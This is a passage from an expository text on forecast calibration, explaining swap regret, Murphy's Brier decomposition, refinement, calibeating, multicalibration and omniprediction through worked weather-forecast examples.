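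Together, the theorem and its converse show that a predictor is calibrated if and only if best response is the best rule in every decision task. It is enough to check tasks with two actions, since the proof of the converse uses no others. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues show a similar result for decision calibration, which they define relative to a chosen set of decision makers. If the set contains every possible decision maker, decision calibration is the same as full calibration.

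A user can lose nothing by trusting a forecaster who is not calibrated. Hu and Wu give an example with two equally common forecasts, 0.4 and 0.6, where the event happens in 20% and 80% of cases, respectively. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the frequency. But a user with a threshold of 0.3 will protect when the forecast is 0.4, even though the event is then too rare to justify it. The users who lose at a given forecast are those whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the frequency.

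### Swap regret

Much of the literature states the result in terms of regret, which is the amount a decision maker could have gained by behaving differently in some specified way. Swap regret allows them to replace each action with another, wherever they took it. If a stands for the best response b(f(X)), the swap regret is

max E[U(σ(a), Y) − U(a, Y)],

where the maximum is over all functions σ from actions to actions. One such σ might replace "accept the risk" with "protect" and leave "protect" as it is. Since σ is also allowed to leave every action alone, swap regret is never negative.

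If the forecasts are calibrated, best responding to them has zero swap regret in every decision task. The theorem implies this because it covers every rule from forecasts to actions, including best responding and then swapping actions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states this result and its converse, that forecasts are calibrated if best responding to them has zero swap regret in every decision task.

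In a single task, however, zero swap regret is a weaker guarantee than having the best rule from forecasts to actions. It means the user can't gain by making the same change at every forecast that led to a given action, but they might still gain by making different changes at those forecasts.

To see the difference, suppose a timid predictor forecasts 0.4 on the 500 days when the original predictor forecasts 0.6, and 0.2 on the others. It still rains on 60% of the days with the higher forecast, so the timid predictor is not calibrated. A user who pays 1 for protection and has a threshold of 0.5 will trust it and never protect, at a cost of 800. Their only possible swap is to protect every day, which would cost 1,000, so their swap regret is zero. But protecting only when the forecast is 0.4 would cost 700.

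This predictor has no swap regret in any task with two actions. Such a task comes down to a threshold, unless one action is always at least as good as the other. Users with thresholds below 0.2 always protect, and users with thresholds above 0.4 never do. Both would be right if they had to act the same way every day, because the base rate is 0.4. Users with thresholds in between protect on the days when it rains 60% of the time and accept the risk on the days when it rains 20% of the time, so they have nothing to gain from a swap either.

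We need a task with a separate action for each forecast. Bairaktari and colleagues use one in which the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the utility is

U(a, y) = 1 − (a − y)².

The best response to a forecast v is to choose v itself, because the Brier score is strictly proper. Each forecast now leads to its own action, so swapping actions is no more restrictive than changing the rule. If the event happens with frequency q(v), the formula for the expected Brier penalty shows that replacing v with q(v) gains (q(v) − v)² on average. The swap regret in this task is therefore

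Σ P(v) · (q(v) − v)²,

which is zero only if the predictor is calibrated. For the timid predictor, replacing 0.4 with 0.6 gains 0.04 on half the days, so the swap regret is 0.02. This proves the converse in the statement by Bairaktari and colleagues. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, also include a version for finite records, which they credit to Kleinberg and colleagues: for any record, there is a decision maker whose swap regret is at least the average squared gap between forecast and frequency.

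External regret is a still weaker comparison, measuring only how much better the decision maker could have done by taking one fixed action throughout. Hu and Wu describe a predictor that forecasts 1/4 on half the occasions, when the event never happens, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. No fixed action beats best response to these forecasts in any task, yet neither forecast matches how often the event happens when it is given. Calibration therefore follows from zero swap regret in every task, but not from zero external regret in every task.

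Kiyani and colleagues point out that even with a bound on external or swap regret, some other rule for choosing actions from forecasts might have done better. The user of the timid predictor, for example, has zero swap regret but 100 in avoidable costs.

### Foster and Vohra's theorem about games

Recent papers usually trace the result to Foster and Vohra (1997), *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*. In the paper, two players play a game repeatedly. In each round, each player forecasts the probabilities of the other's possible moves, then plays a best response to that forecast. Foster and Vohra prove that if the forecasts are calibrated, the distribution of how often each pair of moves occurs converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

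A correlated equilibrium can be described using an umpire who picks a pair of moves at random, from a distribution both players know, and privately recommends to each player their own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player could gain by using a fixed rule to swap recommended moves for others while the other player follows the recommendations. This means that both players have zero swap regret.

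The proof differs from the one above. It starts with all the rounds in which a player chose some move x. In each of them, x was a best response to the player's forecast. If x is a best response to two forecasts, it is also a best response to any weighted average of them, because every move's expected utility is linear in the probabilities. So x is a best response to the player's average forecast over these rounds. If the forecasts are calibrated, this average equals the frequencies of the opponent's moves in these rounds (in the long run, since Foster and Vohra require calibration only in the limit). Therefore x is a best response to those frequencies, and the player could not have gained by replacing x with another move.

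The same argument applies to the user with a threshold of 0.5. On the days when they accept the risk, every forecast is at most 0.5, so the average forecast is too. If that average equals the frequency of rain on those days, it rained on at most half of them, and protecting on all of them would not have been cheaper.

This argument needs less than calibration, because it uses only the average forecast over all the rounds in which the player chose x, and the forecasts in those rounds may differ. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) builds on this by requiring forecasts to be right on average only within each region of forecasts that leads to the same action. This weaker condition is enough to give a particular decision maker no swap regret, but the regions depend on that decision maker's utilities. It also does not settle whether the decision maker could do better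 by acting differently at different forecasts within a region.

In Foster and Vohra's setting, how players break ties between equally good actions can matter. Their example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player always forecasts that the other will show heads with probability one half, so heads and tails are equally good responses. If both show heads in even rounds and tails in odd rounds, each side comes up half the time, so both forecasts are calibrated. But the coins always match, so the player who wants them to differ loses every round and could have won every round by swapping heads and tails.

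Foster and Vohra avoid this by assuming that players always break ties the same way. The players in the example act on the round number as well as the forecast, and the round number happens to be perfectly correlated with the opponent's move. A user who breaks ties by a fixed rule based on the forecast does not have this problem.

Later papers moved the result from games to forecasts that anyone can use, and compare best response with every rule from forecasts to actions, not only with swaps. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, state it for any cost function and any finite set of actions, and credit that version to Noarov and Roth. Their example is a medical facility that gets a patient's risk from a prediction system and must decide whether to treat. The system's developers trained it to minimise a standard measure of error, but the facility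 has its own costs, which the developers may not know.

### Is the theorem a tautology?

Jessica Hullman (2024), in a post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, objects to the way computer scientists present this result. The result assumes that the decision maker has only the forecast to go on and that decisions are judged by their expected value. Under these assumptions, she thinks the claim that calibration is sufficient can "border on tautological", but she writes that it would be easy to conclude that calibration is all anyone needs for good decisions.

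Someone who knows only the forecast v and wants to maximise expected utility should use q(v), the probability of the event given that forecast. Calibration means that q(v) equals v, so they should act as if v were the probability of the event. Replacing q(v) with v is the only substantial step in the proof.

Calibration also doesn't give anyone new information. Hu and Wu point out that someone who watches a miscalibrated predictor for long enough will work out what its forecasts mean, learning in their example to read 0.4 as 0.2 and 0.6 as 0.8. The overconfident predictor and the calibrated one have the same level sets and differ only in the numbers attached to them. With the same kind of record, a user of the overconfident predictor could therefore make decisions as good as those of someone with the calibrated one, whatever their threshold.

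The benefit goes to users who have no such record. A patient deciding whether to have an operation will probably make that decision only once, and cannot spend years comparing a hospital's risk estimates with what happened to earlier patients. If the estimates are calibrated, the patient can use them without adjusting them, and the hospital doesn't have to ask how much each patient dreads surgery.

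Roth and Shi make a similar case for public forecasts. A decision maker who faces the same task repeatedly can run a learning algorithm that drives their swap regret towards zero, but this takes some skill, and each decision maker has to run their own version with their own utilities. With a suitable public forecast, they only have to best respond. The theorem shows that one calibrated forecast can serve all these people at once, and that part of it is not a tautology. We saw that a forecaster who knows a user's threshold can serve that user with numbers that are not probabilities, but the definition of a decision task doesn't make it obvious that a forecaster can serve everyone without knowing any of their thresholds.

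Conversely, no condition weaker than calibration lets every user trust the forecasts. Matching the base rate and usually favouring the right outcome are not enough. The overconfident predictor has the correct average forecast and the same accuracy as the calibrated one, but it misleads users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.7.

Hullman's more practical worry is about experts who use predictions at work. A doctor who talks to a patient often learns information the model lacks, which is partly why hospitals keep doctors involved. If doctors just followed the model's predictions, she notes, the hospital could automate the decision. Doctors may also have to show that they were not negligent in a particular case, and an average over all patients with the same forecast is little help with that. Similarly, the user who protected on an east-wind day with a forecast of 0.6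 did the best they could with the forecast, but still made the more expensive choice for east-wind days with that forecast.

She adds that developers often check calibration before experts start using a model, but only sporadically, if at all, afterwards. Experts are there partly because they may notice when the model's assumptions no longer hold, and an expert who treats every forecast as the true probability is not checking for this. The theorem therefore best supports treating forecasts as true for people like the patient, who have little information of their own and no good way to check the forecaster. It does not show that experts with plenty of information and good ways to check the forecaster should set their own knowledge aside.

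## Why two calibrated forecasts can differ in value

The constant predictor from the thousand-day example is calibrated, but it forecasts 0.4 on wet and dry days alike. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster useless to anyone who already knows the base rate. A forecaster who forecasts only 0 or 1 and is always right is also calibrated. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) describes this forecaster as the ideal weatherman.

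For any calibrated forecast, best response is the best rule based on that forecast, but some forecasts allow better rules than others. The table compares the total losses three users would have over the thousand days if they trusted the constant forecast, the original forecast or the one that uses the wind. Each user loses 2 when it rains and they have no protection.

| Forecasts | Protection costs 0.2 | Protection costs 1 | Protection costs 1.4 |
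|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.2 or 0.6 | 200 | 700 | 800 |
| 0, 0.4 or 0.8 | 150 | 650 | 750 |

The user in the middle column, whose threshold is 0.5, never protects under the constant forecast. Under the wind forecast, they protect on the 250 days with a forecast of 0.8, which costs 250. They don't protect on the 500 days with a forecast of 0.4, and lose another 400 because it rained on 200 of them. They lose nothing on the days with a forecast of 0.

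The other two users gain nothing from the original forecast, because 0.2 and 0.6 are both on the same side of each user's threshold as 0.4. More information helps a user only if it changes what they do on some days. A user with a threshold of 0.9 would not protect under any of these forecasts.

### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The Brier score does reward a forecaster for telling days apart. In 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three parts, which show how.

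As before, P(v) is the share of days with forecast v and q(v) is the frequency of rain on those days. Let m be the base rate. The formula for the expected Brier penalty gives the average penalty on the level set of v as

(q(v) − v)² + q(v)(1 − q(v)).

The first term is zero if the forecast is right for its level set. The second is the variance of the outcome within the level set, which remains even then. To compare it with the variance over all days, write q(v) as m + d(v). Multiplying out gives

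q(v)(1 − q(v)) = m(1 − m) + (1 − 2m) · d(v) − d(v)².

When we average over all the days, the middle term disappears, because the frequencies q(v) average to m and so the differences d(v) average to zero. The Brier score is therefore

Σ P(v)(q(v) − v)² − Σ P(v)(q(v) − m)² + m(1 − m),

or calibration error, minus resolution, plus the variance of the outcome. The calibration error here averages squared gaps, unlike the ECE, which averages absolute ones.

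On the thousand days, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under any forecast. The original forecast has level sets with frequencies 0.2 and 0.6, each 0.2 away from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.04. With the wind forecast, half the days fall in level sets whose frequency equals the base rate and half in level sets whose frequency is 0.4 away from it, so the resolution is 0.08.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
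|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0.4 or 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) treat forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labeling each bin. Resolution depends only on the sorting, and calibration only on whether the labels are right. They argue that a forecaster's expertise lies in the sorting, so experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

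The weather limits how much resolution a forecast can have. If it rains each day with probability one half, independently of everything else, nobody can get a Brier score below 0.25 in the long run. But suppose rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days. A first wet day has a 90% chance of being followed by a second, and a second wet day has a 90% chance of being followed by a dry one. A forecaster who notices this can say 0.9 after the first wet day and 0.1 after the second, and the variance of the outcomes within each of these two bins is only 0.09.

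### Refinement and Blackwell's ordering

The Brier score averages over users with different thresholds, so a better score doesn't guarantee that every user is better off. DeGroot and Fienberg use a stricter comparison called refinement. Take two calibrated forecasters, A and B. A is at least as refined as B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could use a random device to produce calibrated forecasts that take each value as often as B's do.

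Formally, let ν_A(x) and ν_B(y) be the shares of days on which A forecasts x and B forecasts y, and let h(y|x) be the probability that the device turns x into y. DeGroot and Fienberg require that for every y,

Σ h(y|x) · ν_A(x) = ν_B(y) and

Σ h(y|x) · x · ν_A(x) = y · ν_B(y),

where the sums run over A's forecasts x. The first equation makes the new forecasts as frequent as B's, and the second makes them calibrated.

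The wind forecast is more refined than the original one. You can imitate the original by changing every 0 in the wind forecast to 0.2 and every 0.8 to 0.6, and tossing a fair coin to choose between 0.2 and 0.6 whenever the wind forecast is 0.4. On average, the new forecast is then 0.2 on the 250 days when it never rained and on 250 of the east-wind days, 100 of which were wet, so it rained on 100 of these 500 days, or 20%. The new forecast is 0.6 on the other 500 days, and it rained on 300 of them, or 60%.

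The level sets of the two forecasts are not nested. The wind forecast groups all the east-wind days together, while the original splits them between 0.2 and 0.6. This split doesn't help someone who has the wind forecast, because it rained on 40% of the east-wind days in both groups. Dividing a forecaster's level sets further and forecasting the average on each piece always gives a forecast at least as refined, but there are other ways to get one.

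If A is at least as refined as B, then best responding to A's forecasts is at least as good as best responding to B's in every decision task. Suppose a user sees A's forecast, runs the device, and best responds to the resulting forecast. By the two equations, each combination of forecast and outcome is exactly as common as it is for B, so this user gets the same average utility as someone who best responds to B's forecasts. This user is following a (randomised) rule based on A's forecast, and no such rule has higher average utility than best responding to A's forecast directly.

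David Blackwell introduced an ordering of this kind in 1951 to compare scientific experiments. Experiment A is sufficient for experiment B if a random device can turn A's results into results with the same distribution as B's, whatever the truth is. DeGroot and Fienberg treat a forecast as the result of an experiment on whether it will rain, and prove that for calibrated forecasters, refinement is the same as Blackwell's ordering.

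The converse also holds, and we can prove it using only cost-loss users. A user with L = 1 and C = t who trusts a calibrated forecast x pays the smaller of x and t on average. Compared with protecting every day, they save an average of t − x whenever x is below t. DeGroot and Fienberg proved, in effect, that A is at least as refined as B if and only if users' average saving over all forecasts is at least as large with A as with B for every t. We only need to check values of t that A or B could use as forecasts.

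### Calibrated forecasts that refinement cannot rank

For many pairs of calibrated forecasts, neither is better for every decision. Foster and Hart give an example in *Proper Calibeating* with ten days, five of them wet. One forecaster says 0.2 on five days and 0.8 on the other five. The other says 0.5 on six days, 0 on two and 1 on two. Both are calibrated. If rain without protection costs 10, users who trust each forecaster pay the following amounts over the ten days.

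| Forecasts | Protection costs 1 | Protection costs 5 | Protection costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 8 | 40 | 48 |

A user whose protection costs 1 would protect at both 0.2 and 0.8, so those forecasts never change what they do, but a forecast of 0 saves them the cost of protection that day. A user whose protection costs 5 gets no help on the six days with a forecast of 0.5. The forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 lead to lower costs for users with thresholds between 1/3 and 2/3, and the other forecasts lead to lower costs for everyone else.

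The forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a slightly better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 (lower is better). Foster and Hart show that the spherical score, another strictly proper scoring rule, ranks the two forecasters in the opposite order. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that a strictly proper rule always gives the more refined of two calibrated forecasters the better score. When neither is more refined, the ranking depends on the rule, so choosing a rule amounts to deciding which users count most.

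A user who sees both forecasts may be able to combine them instead of choosing one. In Foster and Hart's example, it never rains on the days when one forecaster says 0.2 and the other says 0.5. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) discusses this kind of joint information, which no single forecast contains. But the user can't work out the probability of rain for each combination from calibration alone, because the same pattern of calibrated forecasts can be consistent with many different probabilities.

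Simple ways of combining forecasts don't solve this. DeGroot and Fienberg show that choosing at random which of two calibrated forecasters to follow never gives a forecast more refined than both. Averaging their forecasts can produce one that isn't calibrated. For example, averaging a constant forecast of 0.4 with the forecasts of someone who is always right gives 0.7 on every wet day and 0.2 on every dry day.

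### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast probabilities are, so the sharpest forecasts for a yes-or-no event are 0 and 1. Anyone can forecast 0 or 1 every day, so sharpness is useful only if the forecasts are also calibrated.

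Gneiting and colleagues mainly study quantities such as wind speed, for which a forecast is a whole probability distribution. In their simulation, the state of the atmosphere is a random number μ, and the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and announces this distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always announces the overall distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both pass a standard calibration check, which tests whether the outcome falls equally often in each equally probable part of the forecast distribution. But the ideal forecaster's central 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide, compared with about 4.7 for the climatological forecaster.

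Two other forecasters with deliberately distorted distributions also came close enough to passing that their results looked fine on a chart. This matters because Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one, but acknowledge that several weak kinds of calibration are not enough to make this true.

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proves the conjecture for calibration on level sets. For yes-or-no outcomes, a calibrated forecast's Brier score is the average of v(1 − v) over its forecasts v, which is smaller the closer the forecasts are to 0 or 1. The sharpest calibrated forecast by this measure therefore has the best Brier score. No forecast based on the same information can have a better Brier score than the true probability given that information, which is itself a calibrated forecast.

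Tsyplakov nevertheless agrees with the critics Mitchell and Wallis that the principle is stricter than necessary. A proper scoring rule already accounts for both calibration and sharpness, and perfect calibration may be impossible in practice. If we applied the principle literally, we would have to choose a constant forecast over a slightly miscalibrated one.

### When a miscalibrated forecast is better

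The overconfident predictor from the thousand-day example predicts 0.1 where the original predicts 0.2, and 0.7 where the original predicts 0.6. Its calibration error is 0.01 and its resolution is still 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the constant forecast. A user with a threshold of 0.5 has a total loss of 700 if they trust the overconfident predictor and 800 if they trust the constant forecast.

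The overconfident predictor misleads users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.7, and these users would still be better off with the constant forecast.

Forecasts that are too close to the average don't have this problem. In an example from *Calibeating*, it rains every other day, and the forecasts are the same miscalibrated ones that Hu and Wu's predictor gives, 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. Their Brier score is 1/16, compared with 1/4 for a constant forecast of 50%, which is calibrated. Users with thresholds between 25% and 75% make the right choice every day, and everyone else makes the same choices as they would with the constant forecast.

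This holds more generally for cost-loss users. If a forecast lies between the base rate and the true frequency on its level set, it can only move a user across their threshold in the right direction. An overconfident forecast goes past the true frequency, so it may move a user across a threshold that the true frequency does not cross.

### Calibeating

Miscalibration is easy to correct in hindsight. We can replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on its level set, which turns the overconfident predictor back into the original one. The resolution stays the same and the calibration error falls to zero, so the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.20. Correcting a forecast in advance is harder because the forecaster doesn't yet know these frequencies.

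Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can get almost the same improvement day by day. They call this "calibeating", which means beating another forecaster's Brier score by at least that forecaster's calibration error. The simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. If the overconfident predictor forecasts 0.7 today, and it rained on 58% of earlier days with that forecast, the corrected forecast is 0.58.

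Having to learn the frequencies, rather than correcting the forecasts in hindsight, adds little to the Brier score. Over t days, a forecast value that comes up n times adds at most (ln n + 1)/t. For two values used 500 times each, this bound totals about 0.014, which is more than the 0.01 that the overconfident predictor could gain. For two values used 5,000 times each, it totals about 0.002. The bound holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even if the frequencies never converge.

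The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated themselves, and a user who trusts them can do very badly. In an example from *Proper Calibeating*, dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the original forecast never changes. The corrected forecast is therefore the share of wet days so far. From the third day on, it is exactly 0.5 before every dry day and slightly less than 0.5 before every wet day. A user who takes protection when the forecast is 0.5 or higher then protects on the dry days and not on the wet ones. The difference between 0.5 and slightly less barely affects the Brier score, but it reverses this user's decision.

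A more elaborate method avoids this. It groups the days by both the original forecast and the new one, and uses some randomness to keep the new forecasts close to the observed frequency in each group. Foster and Hart prove that the new forecasts are then approximately calibrated, and that the improvement holds for every decision task with bounded utilities, not just for the Brier score. In the long run, each user gains at least as much as they were losing by trusting the original forecasts, up to an error that the forecaster can make as small as they like. The user with a threshold of 0.15 who trusted the overconfident predictor was losing 50 per thousand days.

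## Multicalibration: the same condition inside many groups

In the thousand-day example, a user who knows the wind can cut their costs from 700 to 650, because among days with the same forecast, it rains at different rates in west and east winds. A forecaster who knows the wind could use it to make the forecasts calibrated separately on west-wind days and on east-wind days.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, extended this requirement to any collection of groups and called it multicalibration. A group is a set of cases that someone can pick out from the features, such as west-wind days or patients over 60. Groups may overlap, and the collection normally includes the group of all cases. A predictor f is multicalibrated for the collection if, for every group S in it and every forecast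 v that occurs in S,

E[Y | f(X) = v and X is in S] = v.

The cases in S with forecast v form a slice. Plain calibration is the special case in which the only group is the set of all cases. If the groups are all days, west-wind days, and east-wind days, the original predictor is not multicalibrated, because wind and forecast divide the thousand days into four slices and the forecast is wrong by 0.2 in each.

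A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average forecast equal the average outcome over each group as a whole. The original predictor is multiaccurate because, for each wind direction, its average forecast is 0.4 and it rained on 200 of the 500 days. The table compares the conditions, assuming that the wind direction and the original forecast are the only information available about each day.

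| Condition | Where the average forecast must equal the average outcome | Forecasts of 0.2 or 0.6 | Forecasts of 0, 0.4 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | In each group | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration | On each level set | Yes | Yes |
| Multicalibration | On each level set within each group | No | Yes |
| Right for every case | For each combination of features | No | Yes |

We can also write multicalibration in terms of the forecast error. Let h be 1 for cases in a group and 0 for all others. The condition is that

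E[h(X) · g(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] = 0

for every group in the collection and every function g of the forecast. Multiaccuracy drops g and calibration drops h. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that complexity theorists had already defined multiaccuracy in 2009 under another name, as a way of replacing a complicated function with a simple one that a given set of tests cannot tell apart from it. Multicalibration has a similar reading. As Gopalan and Hu explain, it is exactly the condition under which real and simulated outcomes look the same even to someone who also knows whether the case belongs to a given group in the collection.

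### Which groups to include

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were mainly concerned with discrimination. Suppose a bank gives every member of a poor community the same forecast, the community's average loan repayment rate. The forecasts are calibrated within the community, but the bank will turn down members who could easily repay. If the collection includes a group of those members, whom the bank might identify from their income and savings, the bank has to give them accurate forecasts too.

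The collection cannot include every group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that almost any imperfect predictor fails on some group, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. Requiring calibration on that group may amount to requiring perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to groups that a simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, can pick out in advance.

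They also distinguish multicalibration from equal error rates. In their example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are calibrated in both cities. But on dry days the forecast was 80% in A and 20% in B, and the mayor of A might complain that the high forecast put off tourists. The forecaster had no way to tell A's two dry days from its wet ones beforehand, so the difference isn't evidence of bias. Multicalibration does not help if the data are unfair or contain too little information about the members of a group.

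### Correcting one slice at a time

A forecaster can make any predictor multicalibrated with a simple procedure:

1. Find a slice in which the average outcome differs from the forecast by more than some tolerance.
2. Shift the forecasts in that slice by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such slice remains.

The thousand days need four corrections. Each column between the first and the last shows the forecast for one of the four slices.

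| Corrections made | 0.2, west | 0.2, east | 0.6, west | 0.6, east | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| One | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Two | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Three | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Four | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

After the first correction, the predictor is no longer calibrated overall, because the only days that still have a forecast of 0.2 are east-wind days, and it rained on 40% of them. With many overlapping groups, correcting one slice can make the forecasts less accurate on several others, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever ends.

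It does end, because every correction lowers the mean squared error. Take a slice with forecast v that contains a share P of all cases, and let d be its average outcome minus v. After the shift, the average squared error on the slice is

E[(Y − v − d)²] = E[(Y − v)²] − 2d · E[Y − v] + d².

On this slice E[Y − v] is d, so the error falls by 2d² − d² = d². Over all cases it falls by P · d², which is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 for each correction in the table. If the procedure only corrects gaps of at least 0.1 in slices with at least 1% of the cases, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.0001. A predictor that starts at 0.5 for every case has an error of 0.25, and the error can't go below zero, so the procedure can make at most 2,500 corrections.

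A predictor may give nearly every case a different forecast, which would leave one case in each slice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore sort forecasts into narrow ranges and skip any slice that makes up only a tiny part of its group. Their guarantee allows a small gap in each remaining slice and exempts a small share of each group. They measure the gap relative to the size of the slice. Otherwise a predictor could satisfy the requirement by spreading a group over so many forecast values that the error at each one looked negligible.

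The finished predictor is the original predictor plus a list of corrections, such as "if the wind is from the west and the current forecast is 0.2, subtract 0.2". The length of the list depends on the tolerance and the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of groups.

### What the procedure needs

The forecaster has to estimate the average outcome in each slice from a limited number of cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound on the number of cases needed that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the bound for a million groups is about twice the bound for a thousand. Halving the tolerance, however, multiplies the bound by about 45.

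Part of the difficulty is that each round of correction reuses the same cases. Earlier corrections affect which slices are examined later, so an apparent gap may be a fluke that earlier rounds helped to create. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise, a technique from privacy research, so that no single case has much influence on the corrections. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, report that later theory has settled how much data is necessary. When error is measured by the average gap within a group, halving it takes about eight times as many cases with the best known methods, which match the theoretical limit, and at least sixteen times as many with the usual step-by-step correction.

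The other requirement is a way to find bad slices. Checking every group takes time proportional to the number of groups, which is impractical if the collection contains every small decision tree over hundreds of features. A faster approach is to train a model to predict the forecast errors. If it does even slightly better than chance, its predictions show where to make a correction. A weak agnostic learner is a program that can always find a pattern in the errors when the collection contains a stronger one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such a learner is enough to achieve multicalibration efficiently, and that any efficient method for multicalibration would also yield such a learner. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some collections have no efficient weak agnostic learner.

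### Users who know which group a case is in

Suppose a user sees the forecast and also knows whether the case belongs to a group S. If the predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups that includes both S and the whole population, the user still cannot do better than best responding to the forecast.

The proof applies the earlier theorem twice. Within S the predictor is calibrated, so if we treat S as the whole population, no rule based on the forecast beats best response there. The predictor is also calibrated outside S. To see this, take a level set with forecast v, let s be the share of its cases in S, and let q be the average outcome among the rest. Calibration for everyone means that

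s · v + (1 − s) · q = v,

so q = v whenever s is below 1. The theorem therefore applies outside S as well, and a user who chooses separate rules for the two parts has no reason to depart from best response in either. They can also work out their average costs inside S from the forecasts, for the same reason that anyone can do this for the whole population with a calibrated predictor.

With the corrected forecasts of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, a user with a threshold of 0.5 pays 650 by trusting the forecast, and can no longer lower that cost by taking the wind into account.

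The guarantee covers someone who knows about one group in the collection, but it covers someone who knows about two groups only if the collection also contains their intersection. Suppose a predictor forecasts 0.4 on 400 days, and it rains as follows.

| | Winter | Summer | Both seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| West wind | 60 of 100 days | 20 of 100 days | 80 of 200 days |
| East wind | 20 of 100 days | 60 of 100 days | 80 of 200 days |
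| Both winds | 80 of 200 days | 80 of 200 days | 160 of 400 days |

The predictor is multicalibrated for west, east, winter and summer, because it rained on 40% of the days in each. Someone who knows only the wind, or only the season, should treat the forecast as the true probability. If protection costs 1 and rain without it costs 2, the threshold for protecting is 0.5, so a user who follows the forecast never protects and loses 320. A user who knows both the wind and the season can protect on the 200 days when the rate of rain is 60%. This costs 200, and rain on 40 of the other days costs another 80, for a total of 280.

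A forecaster can add the intersections to the collection, but their number grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.5 billion groups that fix the values of some features and ignore the others, and most contain very few cases. Users may also know things the features don't include, such as a doctor's own confidence in a diagnosis.

### Omniprediction

So far we have compared best response with other rules based on the forecast. A user might instead ignore the forecast and use a rule based directly on the features. Calibration alone does not guarantee that trusting the forecast is as good as using such a rule. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, trusting the constant forecast costs 800, while a rule based on the features could cost 650.

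Machine learning rules are usually trained for one particular loss, which assigns a penalty to each combination of action and outcome. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) show in *Omnipredictors* that a rule trained this way can be of little use to someone with a different loss, even after recalibration. In their example, each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with a threshold of one half should act when x₁ is larger than x₂, so a good score for this user is x₁ − x₂. A case with features 0.1 and 0.3 and a case with features 0.8 and 1.0 both have a score of −0.2, but their true probabilities are 0.25 and about 0.44. Recalibration gives cases with the same score the same forecast, so a user with a threshold of 0.3, who should act only in the second case, can't treat the two differently.

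An omnipredictor avoids this problem. Given a class of losses and a benchmark class of rules that use the features, f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the class, there is a function k from forecasts to actions with

average loss of k(f(X)) ≤ average loss of the best rule in the benchmark class + δ,

where δ is a small error. The best rule may be different for each loss, but the predictor stays the same. In the theorem by Gopalan and colleagues, k is essentially best response, so a user with a new loss can work it out without any further data.

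They prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. Actions here are numbers, such as doses of a drug, and convexity means that the loss from the average of two doses is never more than the average of their losses. The proof also extends the idea of a group to a rule c that assigns a number to each case. Multicalibration then means that c is uncorrelated with the outcome on each level set of a calibrated predictor. When c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this is the same condition as before. The argument on the level set of v is as follows.

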